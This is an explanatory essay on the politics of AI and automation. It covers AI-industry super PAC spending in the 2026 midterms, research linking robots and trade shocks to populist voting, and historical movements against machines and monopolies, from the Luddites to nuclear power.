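The AI industry tried to influence the elections through super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't coordinate with candidates. Two networks did most of the spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

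Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage uses a different tracker, which gives $72.3 million. Of that, $27.9 million came from the side that favors light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules or attack the industry, though an AI company supplied a good part of that second sum.

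Leading the Future won many races, but mostly in safe seats. It entered three competitive general-election races and lost all of them, including South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million on Graham. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found the same pattern for AI and cryptocurrency groups combined. They spent $250 million in total, and most of the money they spent in competitive races went to losing candidates.

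Public First's results are more informative because it backed candidates from both parties with the same aim. In the competitive races that Gage lists, the Democrats it backed won and the Republicans mostly lost. If voters had been choosing candidates for their views on AI, Republicans who favored safeguards should have done better. In Florida's 25th district, the two networks supported opposite sides, and the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First. Party clearly mattered more in that race than the source of the AI money, though one House race proves little.

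Two smaller groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, attacked candidates they considered too close to the industry. Gage credits them with eleven defeats out of eleven, but Husted appears on both groups' lists, so there were ten candidates. Nine were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California. A wave toward the Democrats can't explain his loss, but a single incumbent can lose for many local reasons.

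The most expensive fight was in a Democratic primary for the House. In June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had helped write New York's AI safety law. Bores lost even though Public First spent more, about $15 million, to support him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry defeated Bores without getting an opponent of regulation in his place.

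These results are better evidence about the effect of campaign spending than about voters' views on AI. Alberto notes that the industry's political groups have avoided defending AI in their advertisements because the subject is so unpopular. A voter who rejected a candidate after seeing an advertisement about something else wasn't passing judgment on AI. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million left in November and says it will return in 2028.

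### What a better test would look like

A national election gives only one result, and no one can rerun it without AI. Elections in smaller areas offer something closer to an experiment. Researchers could take places where a company had proposed a data center and compare how their vote changed between 2022 and 2026 with the change in similar places where no company had. The estimated effect is

(change near a proposal) − (change elsewhere)

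Suppose Democrats rose from 40% to 49% near proposed data centers and from 40% to 46% elsewhere. The general swing toward Democrats would account for six points of the rise near the proposed sites, and the data centers could account for the other three. The comparison works only if both sets of places would otherwise have shifted by the same amount. Developers choose places with cheap land and good power lines, and these might have been drifting toward one party anyway, so researchers would need to check that both sets had also moved together in earlier elections. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) suggested that data centers had influenced some state elections, particularly where large new ones were planned, but no exit poll had included a question about them. Precinct results from both years would allow a proper comparison.

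Surveys could also make people choose between AI and other priorities. POLITICO found that 47% of people would be more likely to support a Democrat who opposed a data center, but they weren't asked to weigh this against anything else. A better survey would show each person two invented candidates whose party, position on AI and plans for prices varied at random. Researchers could then measure how much AI matters to Republicans by checking how much more often they chose a Democrat when only the AI position changed. Interviewing the same voters in 2026 and 2028 would also help, especially if interviewers asked people who had switched parties for their reasons before mentioning AI.

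Campaigns could run the most convincing experiment themselves. A super PAC could randomly choose which of several hundred similar precincts receive leaflets about a candidate's record on AI, then compare the official results. The $20 million that Leading the Future has left would pay for a very large experiment, but neither network has much reason to publish a result that embarrasses it.

All of this would measure public anger in 2026, which was mostly about electricity bills and land. The scenarios predict a revolt over jobs, and AI has so far eliminated too few jobs to test that prediction. Younger union members in Michigan told Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns there, that they feared for the careers they were starting, but such fear is spread across the country and hard to compare from place to place. Job losses would probably be more concentrated. If AI caused many call centers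 to close before 2028, researchers could compare the vote in towns that lost them with the vote in similar towns that never had one.

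## Whether workers hurt by automation turn to populists

Researchers have already made such comparisons for industrial robots, which have been replacing factory workers in western Europe and the US since the 1990s. That is long enough to study how those workers and their neighbors voted over several elections. The people and places most exposed to robots moved toward the radical right in Europe and toward Donald Trump in the US.

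### How researchers link robots to votes

Election surveys rarely ask people whether a robot took their job, and many people wouldn't know. Researchers therefore estimate how exposed each area is from the industries in it:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × rise in robots per thousand workers in that industry nationwide)

If 20% of a district's workers build cars, and car makers add ten robots per thousand workers while no other industry adds any, the district's exposure rises by 0.2 × 10 = 2. In a district where only 2% of workers build cars, it rises by 0.2. The researchers then check whether the vote changed more in the first district.

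Something other than robots could cause a difference in votes. A region's factories might buy robots because they are already in trouble, and that trouble might anger voters. To get around this, researchers use an instrument, something that predicts local robot adoption but should have no other connection with local votes. A common choice is the number of robots that the same industries adopted in other countries. If car makers everywhere buy robots because the machines have improved, the local purchases probably have little to do with local problems. The method fails if something else, such as a slump in world demand for cars, hits the industry in every country at once.

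### Western Europe

*We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) used this method on elections in 14 western European countries between 1993 and 2016. Districts more exposed to robots moved toward nationalist and radical-right parties. The left gained nothing, and its mainstream parties may have lost votes.

District totals can hide the effects on individuals, because robots make some residents better off and others worse off. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), the same three researchers estimated exposure person by person in 13 countries. They based each estimate on the job that someone like that person would probably have had before robots were introduced. Current jobs would have been misleading, because a man who lost his job in a car plant and now drives a van would look safe from robots.

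As an example with invented numbers, suppose a man's age, schooling and region would once have given him a 50% chance of doing assembly work and a 50% chance of driving. If assembly work scores 0.8 for how easily a machine can do it and driving scores 0.2, his vulnerability is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The researchers combined each person's vulnerability with the pace of robot adoption in their country that year.

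A Bocconi University study found that people at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th. That difference is large, since average support for these parties in the sample was about 5%. In northern France in 2002, the gap between the most and least exposed residents reached 6.5 points. More exposed people also felt worse off, were less likely to have a permanent contract, and were less satisfied with their government and with democracy.

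The estimate adjusts for attitudes to immigration and fears of losing status. If automation makes people more hostile to immigrants, the estimate therefore leaves out part of automation's effect. But the measure relies heavily on age, sex and education, and less-educated men in industrial regions may have had other reasons to move right. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig describes automation as one of many causes.

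Workers at risk from automation tend to want the government to do more about inequality, so it is not obvious why these voters chose the right. Anelli and colleagues suggest that promises of compensation lost credibility as government budgets tightened and the main parties of left and right adopted similar welfare policies. Stanig suspects that the decline of labor unions, which used to connect factory workers to left-wing parties, is at least part of the explanation. When the study came out, he and his colleagues were collecting data to test this.

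### The US election of 2016

In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) studied whether robots helped elect Trump. They compared the rise in robot exposure between 2011 and 2015 in 722 local labor markets with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties. The size of the effect depends heavily on the method.

| Method | Extra points for Trump per additional robot per thousand workers |
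|---|---|
| Simple comparison of counties | 2.0 |
| Comparison within states, with all controls | 0.5 |
| Same controls, with each area's 1980 industries as the instrument | 1.3 |
| Same controls, with 1980 industries and European robot adoption as the instrument | 6.8, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero |

The controls include education, race, unemployment, manufacturing jobs and imports from China. The last estimate is close to useless because European robot adoption barely predicted American adoption once all the controls were included.

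Frey and colleagues prefer the estimate of 1.3. The average county's exposure rose by 0.82, which at that rate would have gained Trump about 1.1 points. The average Republican gain was 5.9 points, so robots would account for less than a fifth of it.

Even a small effect can matter in a close election. Using their preferred estimate, the researchers calculated that if robot exposure had grown 95% less, Trump would have lost Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and Hillary Clinton would have won the presidency by 278 electoral votes to 260. But her victory depends on Pennsylvania, which she would have won by only 0.01 percentage points. With the estimate of 0.5 from the second row of the table, the same calculation changes the result only in Michigan, and Trump still wins the presidency.

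The study is therefore good evidence that automation helped Trump, but much weaker evidence that he would have lost without it. It also compares counties, so it can't show that the workers who lost jobs were the ones who changed their votes. Trump barely mentioned technology in his campaign, so few of these voters can have expected him to limit robots.

### Imports from China

Chinese imports did similar damage to American factory towns. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and colleagues (2020) found that US counties more exposed to these imports shifted toward Republican presidential candidates between 2000 and 2016. In elections to Congress, more exposed areas became less likely to elect moderate Democrats. Those that were mostly white became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those where minorities formed the majority became more likely to elect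 liberal Democrats.

Economic damage does not always help the right. The same shock strengthened the right in some places and the left in others, and AI could do the same if it hurt both conservative towns and liberal cities.

Robots and imports mostly hit different places. When Frey and colleagues added Chinese imports, offshoring and routine work to their controls, the estimated effect of robots hardly changed. Colantone told Bocconi University that import competition sent entire industrial districts into decline, while firms that adopt robots tend to be successful and produce wealth that governments could use to help the losers. Voters in Europe nevertheless reacted to robots and imports in much the same way.

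### Who gets the blame

*Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit 2022) reviews the American research and finds that it has established a backlash against globalization but not against automation. One possible reason is that people hurt by automation often blame foreigners.

The political scientist Nicole Wu tested this with a national survey from the 2016 US election. Workers in jobs at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want less immigration, even after she controlled for the usual explanations of those views. Wu concludes that they are blaming immigrants and foreign workers for harm done by technology. Some of that blame may be accurate, since a factory worker can face competition from both a robot and a plant in China. But an experiment described by Anelli and colleagues is consistent with Wu's conclusion. Participants deciding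 whom a company should lay off chose more immigrants when the company was bringing in labor-saving machines than when it was only restructuring.

Telling people about the threat that automation poses to jobs does not seem to change their policy preferences. Baobao Zhang, then at MIT, tested this in three studies and got the same result each time, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). People who saw evidence that automation was the greater danger still opposed immigration and trade. They also became no more likely to support policies that would prepare workers for new technology, according to Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019).

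Still, many people do see technology as a cause of job loss. In a 2014 survey cited by Frey and colleagues, 35% of Americans aged 25 to 54 who were out of work but able to work gave technology as a reason, slightly more than the 32% who mentioned jobs going overseas. In 2017, 58% of Americans thought there should be limits on how many jobs businesses could give to machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper than people.

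Restricting automation had public support years before the current anger about AI, but no major candidate campaigned on it. Candidates did offer tariffs and a border wall, and many voters chose those. Their choice may reflect what politicians offered as much as whom voters blamed.

### Whether the makers of AI will take the blame

In *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc argue that people judge an economic change by which groups gain and lose from it. Moving jobs abroad provokes a strong political reaction because it benefits an identifiable group of outsiders. Automation usually benefits no such group.

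AI might differ from earlier automation because politicians can more easily blame specific companies and executives for lost jobs. Few factory workers could have named the company that made the robot beside them, but the heads of the leading AI companies are famous and have predicted mass job losses themselves. Employers have also attributed layoffs to AI. In 2025, IBM announced that it had replaced hundreds of employees with AI chatbots.

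These targets are rich executives, so they suit a campaign against elites better than one against immigrants. In the US, that would tend to help the left. In Britain or India, though, the best-known AI companies are also foreign, and a nationalist could attack them for that. Employers who announce that AI replaced their workers may stop doing so if they begin to lose customers as a result.

The closest test so far is a survey in *What is Work For?*, by a researcher at Oxford University and Google DeepMind, which funded the work. It covered 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the US, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. The Indian respondents were mostly educated city dwellers, so their answers are a poor guide to India as a whole.

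People who thought AI was likely to replace them within ten years were no more likely than others to support a right-wing or populist party. Among manual and service workers, the best estimate is that each standard deviation increase in perceived threat was associated with slightly less support. For a party with 30% support, the margin of error would run from about 2.7 points less support to 1.4 points more. The result for office workers was not significantly different.

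In a second question, workers said whether they expected AI to harm the number and quality of jobs in their industry. Those who expected more harm were no more likely to support these parties either. In two of the four groups of workers, sorted by what they valued in a job, those who expected more harm were significantly less likely to support them. Among workers who valued their work for its own sake, each standard deviation increase in expected harm was associated with about 18% lower odds of support.

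In the British part of the survey, people who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry were more likely to agree that the system is rigged for the rich and powerful, and many of them also favored more redistribution. British office workers who expected AI to replace them leaned further left on economic questions, while manual workers did not. These results are consistent with people blaming the rich more than foreigners.

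But these correlations come from a single moment, and they may arise because people who already distrust the system expect the worst from AI. The question about being replaced is also a bad measure of fear. Except among people who worked mainly for the money, about half of those who expected AI to replace them thought it would be good for the number of jobs in their industry. The survey also counts right-wing and populist parties together, so it would miss a voter who moved from a conservative party to a populist one. It is fair evidence that worry about AI had not pushed workers to the right by mid-2026, but it can't show how they would vote after losing their jobs.

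### What people want governments to do

Magistro, Borwein and colleagues surveyed 6,000 Americans and Canadians in November 2023 for *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*. Each person read four short scenarios, drawn from a set of 81, in which either AI or offshoring changed prices and the number of jobs. In one, AI halved the price of smartphones and eliminated a quarter of factory jobs but increased data science jobs by 25%. People then rated possible government responses from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support).

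Retraining had the highest average, about 4, followed by regulation and then social spending. Limits on immigration averaged 3.4 and limits on trade 3.2. Republicans, however, gave immigration limits 4.0, their highest average for any response. Limiting immigration would not stop companies from using AI, and it might encourage them to by making workers scarcer and more expensive.

In an experiment described in an essay about the survey, Wu told Americans that robots threatened jobs. Republicans became more hostile to immigrants and Democrats more hostile to trade, while almost nobody wanted to slow the technology. Zhang's subjects hardly changed their minds, so the two sets of results differ on how much a warning matters, but people did not turn against the technology in either study.

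That may no longer hold for AI. The survey from 2023 already found regulation popular in both parties, and voters have since banned data centers in several American towns. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) found strong support for regulating AI in all seven countries it studied, including Brazil, China, Germany and South Africa. In December 2025, the researchers showed pairs of invented proposals to 14,239 people and asked which they preferred. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Whether a proposal put governments or companies in charge affected their choices only about a quarter as much, and they had no clear preference between the two when the proposal concerned AI at work.

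Support for regulation did not depend on a person's occupation or on whether they leaned left or right. This weakens the idea that threatened workers will form a voting bloc against AI. If accountants, nurses and warehouse workers all want rules in similar numbers, a party can promise the rules without becoming the party of any one occupation. Lundgren and Tallberg did find that elites, meaning people with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs, cared less than everyone else about putting safety ahead of innovation. A populist could use that gap, though both groups prefer safety.

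Retraining might also reduce the political damage from layoffs. The essay cites research by Yotam Margalit, which found that during George W. Bush's presidency, incumbent parties did better in counties where more laid-off workers qualified for retraining programs. It also cites a study of European democracies in which people who turned to the far right after economic harm tended to stay there. If workers hurt by AI do the same, help that arrives after they have voted for populists may be too late to prevent a realignment.

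### Why office workers may react differently

The robot studies mostly describe factory workers without degrees. AI threatens a different group, office workers, who seem aware of the risk. In *What is Work For?*, 40% of office workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace them within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers.

Office workers have weaker ties to the parties that gained votes from the spread of robots. In the same survey, people with a degree had about 39% lower odds of supporting a right-wing or populist party than similar people without one. Graduates also vote more often. Office layoffs might therefore produce more votes than the same number of layoffs did in factory towns, but a larger share of those votes would probably go to the left or to centrist parties.

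If Stanig is right that weak unions helped the radical right, whether office workers hurt by AI turn to populists also depends heavily on whether they have strong unions. Hollywood's writers had a union that could strike over AI, but a junior analyst at a bank usually has nothing similar, and a graduate who never gets a first job doesn't even have former colleagues to organize with. A German study cited by Anelli and colleagues found the same problem with robots, as factories that used more of them had fewer openings for people entering the job market.

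The case for expecting office workers to turn left has a serious weakness because it overlooks status. Several political scientists think that losing income pushes people toward parties that promise redistribution, while losing social standing pushes them toward parties that promise to restore an older order. On this account, robots helped the right because factory work had given men respect as well as wages. Lawyers and accountants may have even more standing to lose. The loss of status could also explain why welfare payments, which replace only wages, did little to reduce the backlash against earlier automation.

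*What is Work For?* tests part of this by asking workers how much guaranteed income would persuade them to quit. About three-quarters would quit for their current salary or less, which suggests that money could satisfy most people. But 20% would refuse even 120% of their salary, and office workers were somewhat more likely to refuse than manual workers. The survey probably underestimates how many would be angry despite the money, because choosing to leave hurts a person's pride much less than being told that a machine does the job better.

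The pace of change may matter as much as who is hurt. In 2015, after decades of adoption, the US had only 1.7 industrial robots for every thousand workers. The studies therefore measure how people vote when a technology spreads slowly and mostly through factories. They offer no close precedent for how office workers would vote if AI replaced a large share of them within one presidential term.

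## What earlier movements against machines and monopolies achieved

The research on robots covers only their effect on voting. Older conflicts over machines and monopolies lasted long enough to show which laws followed and what happened to the technology. The table compares four of these conflicts.

| Movement | Who was hurt | Whom they blamed | Party that took up the cause | Law that followed | What happened to the technology |
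|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, England, 1811–16 | Skilled textile workers | Employers who cut pay or broke the customs of the trade | None | Death penalty for breaking frames | It kept spreading |
| Swing riots, England, 1830–31 | Farm laborers | Farmers, clergy and poor-relief officials | None, though the Whigs may have gained votes | Voting reform that left laborers out | Threshing machines stayed rare in many districts for about ten years |
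| Farmers against railroads, US, 1870s–1896 | Farmers who shipped and stored grain | Railroads and grain warehouses | People's Party, then the Democrats | State price limits, then federal regulation | It kept growing, under regulation |
| Anti-nuclear movement, from the 1970s | Few people directly, but many feared accidents | Electricity companies and governments | The Greens in Germany | A ban in Austria and a phase-out in Germany | It ended in Germany, never started in Austria and stalled in the US |

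### The Luddites

The Luddites were textile workers in the English Midlands and North who broke machines in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. Their campaign began around Nottingham, where people knitted stockings on hand-operated frames. According to Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, the frame had been invented about two centuries earlier, and the knitters objected mainly to how employers used it. Employers hired workers who had served no apprenticeship, paid in goods instead of cash, and made cheap stockings on extra-wide frames. In early 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold removed a part from each frame and left the parts in churches, to be returned when employers treated the knitters fairly. When that failed, a crowd smashed about 60 frames in one night. That November, attackers at a hosier's house in Bulwell destroyed all the wide frames and left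 the ordinary ones alone.

Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called this kind of attack "collective bargaining by riot". He distinguished it from hostility to new machines, which also existed but was weaker than in legend. In an 1814 letter, the town clerk of Nottingham explained why knitters broke frames instead of going on strike. Most firms owned the frames and rented them to knitters scattered across many villages, which gave the firms control over their workers. Breaking the frames stopped production without a strike fund and prevented firms from using replacement workers.

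Hardly any of these workers could vote. They had petitioned Parliament, once with supposedly more than 130,000 signatures, but in 1809 Parliament repealed the old law against hiring unapprenticed workers in the woollen trades. No party took up their cause afterward. A few members of Parliament opposed the government's response. One said on February 17, 1812, that he would have liked to support the government but could not vote for its bill, according to Hansard's *Frame Work Bill*. Three days later, another condemned the attacks but questioned whether the bill would stop them.

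Parliament's Frame Breaking Act of March 20, 1812, made breaking a stocking or lace frame punishable by death. The maximum penalty had been fourteen years in a penal colony. The act also made it a crime for knitters to fail to report damage to a frame they rented. The government sent 12,000 troops to the affected counties, more than Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's armies in Portugal and Spain in 1808.

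The new law probably did little to end the attacks. Horn (2005), in *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution*, dates their decline in the Midlands to February, before the law took effect, and describes further outbreaks until early 1817. The law didn't cover the Yorkshire cloth trade, where workers were attacking the machines that trimmed finished cloth, so prosecutors there had to charge them with other capital crimes. The *Proceedings at York Special Commission, January 1813* include the trials of 64 Luddites, the first for burglary, and The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* gives the number hanged as 17. Across England, courts hanged more than thirty Luddites in 1812 and 1813. Parliament later replaced the death penalty for frame-breaking with transportation to a penal colony, then restored the death penalty in 1817.

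The Luddites won some wage increases, but many employers soon broke their promises. In the Midlands, Luddites destroyed about 1,000 of 25,000 frames, far too few to change the industry. Machine-breakers had done better in Wiltshire in 1802, where attacks on mills kept new cloth-finishing machines out of most workshops for several years. The cloth finishers were highly skilled, so employers found them hard to replace.

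Hobsbawm thought timing helped explain why workers seldom stopped a machine for good. Employers usually introduced machines in prosperous years, when displaced workers could find other jobs and few would fight. By the next slump, employers had trained new workers to run the machines, and the displaced workers could damage the machines but not stop their use. AI could follow the same pattern. Companies are adopting it during an investment boom. If mass layoffs come only in a later recession, companies may already have reorganized their offices around AI.

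Horn's comparison with France suggests that the government's response mattered as much as the workers' tactics. French workers destroyed machines in 1789, at the start of the Revolution, and fear of another popular uprising discouraged French manufacturers from mechanizing for years afterward. English manufacturers, unlike the French, could count on the army to protect them.

### The Swing riots

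Nineteen years after the first Luddite attacks, farm laborers rose up across southern and eastern England. They sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing", burned barns and haystacks, and demanded higher wages. They also broke threshing machines, which separated grain from its husks. Before then, threshing by hand had provided up to half of a laborer's winter income. A horse-powered machine let one worker do the work of five, and a water-powered one the work of ten.

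The first gang to break threshing machines, in the Elham Valley in Kent, received only four days in jail, although the law allowed seven years' transportation to a penal colony. Laborers elsewhere took the sentence as a sign that the gang had been right, and the movement spread. By the end of 1830, rioters had attacked 514 threshing machines.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements mentioning the machines, added those listed in farming surveys, and compared the machines' locations with records of riots in 9,674 parishes, the small districts that ran local affairs. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with at least one.

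Farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the machines' effect on unrest. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type as an instrument for machine adoption, much as later researchers used foreign robot adoption. Early machines could thresh only wheat at a profit, and in Britain wheat grew less easily on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in 1830, but they had not had more unrest in earlier decades. Using this method, they estimated that each extra recorded machine led to about 6.4 more riots.

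That number is too high to take literally. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, so the machines would account for

0.062 × 6.4 ≈ 0.40 riots per parish,

but the actual average was only 0.31. The likeliest reason is that most machines never appeared in a newspaper. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a threshing machine, only 36 had published an advertisement mentioning one, so each recorded machine may stand for several others. The study gives strong evidence that the machines caused riots and much weaker evidence about how many.

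The effect also depended on whether laborers had other ways to earn a living. In the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing town, where people could leave for factory jobs, the link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong as in the other half. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land where laborers used to graze animals. Caprettini and Voth treat these comparisons as suggestive because they could not use the soil method for them. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth said of modern automation that the more jobs technology destroys, the more a country needs a welfare system that protects the people who lose out.

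A new machine was seldom enough to start a revolt. Griffin points out that farmers in many districts had used threshing machines for decades before anyone attacked the machines. In West Sussex, the riots came nearly 40 years after the first machine. By 1830, however, the economy was in a depression, unemployment was high and poor relief had been cut. People can tolerate a technology for years and then turn against it when times get worse.

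The government crushed the revolt, executing 19 people, imprisoning 644 and sending 505 to the penal colony in Van Diemen's Land, now Tasmania. Employers soon took back most of the wage increases. But the rioters had more success against machines than the Luddites had. In many districts, threshing machines did not come back into general use until the early 1840s, and Hobsbawm thought this might have been the most effective machine-breaking.

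Some farmers helped the rioters by leaving their machines outside to be destroyed. Many magistrates advised farmers to stop using the machines, until the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, ordered the magistrates to protect machines like any other property. Small farmers disliked competing with large ones who could afford the machines. Hand threshing was also cheap because so many laborers were out of work, so a farmer who gave up his machine lost little. An earlier draft of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the riot areas, but the published article does not include this result.

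### How the riots may have helped pass the Reform Act

The riots may also have changed how Britain elected its Parliament. At most 3% of the English population could vote in 1830, and most of the new industrial cities had no members of their own. Of the two main factions, the Whigs wanted to give seats to those cities and votes to more property owners, and the Tories opposed this. In March 1831 the Whigs' reform bill passed a crucial vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, called an election to win a safer majority.

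Most of the riots took place between the elections of 1830 and 1831. *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) compares the number of riots within 10 kilometers of each of the 244 English constituencies with the election results. It finds that each additional riot raised the share of seats won by Whigs and their Radical allies by 0.47 percentage points. The riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which came before most of them, and riots more than 50 kilometers away had no clear effect. Aidt and Franck conclude that voters who had seen the violence supported a limited reform because they feared a revolution.

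They credit the riots with about half of the reformers' gains, but their own figures give a lower share. The reformers' average share of seats rose from 42.9% to 56.6%, and the riots would have raised it to 48.1%:

(48.1 − 42.9) / (56.6 − 42.9) = 5.2 / 13.7 ≈ 38%

Other methods in the same study give effects two to five times as large, enough to explain the whole gain. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, argues that these larger estimates result from ignoring differences in how constituencies responded. He rejects both the claim that the riots got the bill through and the claim that fear of revolution drove voters to the Whigs. The smaller estimate is safer, and it implies that most of the reformers' gains had other causes.

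Even if Aidt and Franck are right, the laborers gained very little. The Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate to between 4% and 6% of the English population and did not give farm laborers the vote. The Whigs had also been in office during most of the repression. Politicians with very different aims from the rioters' used fear of the riots to pass a reform they had wanted for years. Politicians could likewise use anger about AI to pass a law they had already drafted, for example on online speech or trade.

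### Farmers against the railroads

American farmers had the vote and used it. After the Civil War, farmers in the Midwest needed railroads to carry their grain and elevators, tall warehouses beside the tracks, to store it. Many could reach only one railroad, which might charge them more for a short journey than it charged other customers for a long one. They also distrusted the elevators. According to American Heritage, traders treated the receipts that Chicago's elevator owners issued for stored grain almost like bank notes, but the owners turned out not to deserve that trust.

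The farmers' main organization was the Grange, founded in 1867. In the early 1870s, Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin passed the Granger laws, which regulated what railroads and warehouses could charge. Munn & Scott, a Chicago elevator firm, challenged an 1871 Illinois law, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in 1877. The vote was 7–2, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Munn vs Illinois*, and the majority held that a state could regulate property "affected with a public interest". Chief Justice Morrison Waite wrote that people who disliked such laws "must resort to the polls, not to the courts".

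The companies went back to the courts, which gradually began to rule in their favor. In 1886, the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate railroad traffic that crossed state lines. Much of the grain crossed state lines, so only Congress could now protect the farmers. In 1887, it passed the Interstate Commerce Act, which required railroads to charge "reasonable and just" rates and set up the Interstate Commerce Commission to enforce this. In 1890, the Court ruled that judges could review the rates that states set, a decision that Oxford University Press (2013) describes as practically overruling the one from 1877. In 1897, the Court held that the new commission had no power to set rates. Congress granted that power in 1906, 35 years after the Illinois law and under a Republican president, Theodore Roosevelt.

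By then the farmers' own party had already risen and declined. The People's Party, or Populists, brought together indebted farmers and workers whose wages had stagnated. Its 1892 platform, in the text published by Hanover College, called for the government to "own and operate the railroads", along with the telegraph and telephone. That year the party won 8.5% of the presidential vote and carried Colorado, Idaho, Kansas and Nevada. This was a very good result for a new party, well above the 5% that Burnham took as an early sign of realignment.

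In 1896 the Democrats nominated William Jennings Bryan, who shared many of the Populists' aims, and the People's Party supported him instead of running its own candidate. He lost to the Republican William McKinley by 46.7% to 51% (Milestone Documents, *Populist Party*), and the People's Party never recovered.

The Populists lost their most radical demand in the merger. They still called for government ownership of the railroads in their own 1896 platform, but the Democrats called only for a stronger commission in theirs. If a major party takes up the anger about AI, as Leicht expects, it may likewise adopt the movement's complaints and drop its boldest remedies. A lasting realignment also seems to have followed, which Campbell dates to around 1896, but it favored the Republicans, partly because many city workers did not share the farmers' interests.

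Still, the Populists influenced policy long after they stopped winning elections. In 1892 the party demanded a graduated income tax and the direct election of senators, and by 1913 the country had both. A movement against AI could likewise fail within a few years and still see its demands become law a generation later, although under many forecasts of AI progress that would be too late to affect how the most powerful systems develop.

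### Why the government took over the railroads in 1917

The federal government did take control of the railroads, 25 years after the Populists first asked for it. After the US entered the First World War in 1917, trains carrying war supplies to the East Coast ports backed up and could not be unloaded. The railroad companies competed for traffic and could not coordinate well enough to clear the lines. In December, President Woodrow Wilson took over the railroads under a wartime law and put his treasury secretary in charge.

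This nationalization gave the government direct control, but the companies kept their property. Congress guaranteed them an income based on their earnings in the years before the takeover. After the war, railroad unions campaigned for permanent public ownership. Congress refused, and the companies regained control of their railroads in March 1920, under a stronger regulatory commission.

Populist voters had spent years demanding public ownership of the railroads without success, but a war brought government control within months, without an election on the question. A government could take control of AI in the same way if it decided that rival companies were wasting scarce chips or failing to protect their models from foreign spies. Such a takeover would probably have different aims from today's proposals for public stakes in AI companies. Wilson wanted the trains to run faster, and a wartime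 president would presumably want to increase the power and supply of AI.

The farmers' campaign may have made the takeover easier, because decades of regulation had accustomed Americans to the idea that railroads owed the public something. But we can't tell from the American case alone how much this mattered, since Britain also took control of its railways, at the start of the war in 1914, without an American-style populist party.

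### Nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power came closest to achieving what today's critics of AI want, since they stopped a major technology in some rich democracies. They did it in different ways in Austria, Germany and the US.

In November 1978, Austria held a referendum on whether to open its first nuclear power plant, which had already been built at Zwentendorf. Just over half of voters said no. The following month, parliament banned nuclear power, and the plant never opened, though Austria continued to import electricity from neighbors with nuclear plants. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, which led some of his opponents to vote against the plant. He stayed, and six months after the referendum his party won its largest majority ever. Austrians had rejected his energy policy but kept him in office, much as American voters in 2026 banned local data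 centers while voting for their usual party.

In Germany, the anti-nuclear movement had to build a party. Protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975, and the authorities eventually abandoned the project. Activists from this and other campaigns founded the Greens in 1980, and the party entered the national parliament in 1983. Germany's voting system gives seats to any party with at least 5% of the vote, so the Greens could gain power without winning a majority anywhere. In 1998 they joined the national government as junior partner to the Social Democrats, and in 2002 the two parties passed a law to phase out nuclear power.

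A conservative government under Angela Merkel weakened that law in 2010 by letting the reactors run longer. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused a disaster at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Merkel shut the oldest German reactors within days, and parliament soon voted to close the rest. The last three stopped in April 2023, almost half a century after the occupation at Wyhl. The final decision came from a party that had long supported nuclear power, but the movement had prepared Germany for it in a way that most other countries were not prepared, and they kept their reactors after Fukushima.

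The American case is the most disputed. Electricity companies ordered many reactors in the early 1970s, then stopped ordering them and canceled dozens. Orders collapsed several years before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, although people often blame the collapse on the accident and the protests that grew after it. After the oil crisis of 1973, demand for electricity grew much more slowly than companies had expected, while interest rates and construction costs rose. On this account, the reactors would have failed commercially even if nobody had protested.

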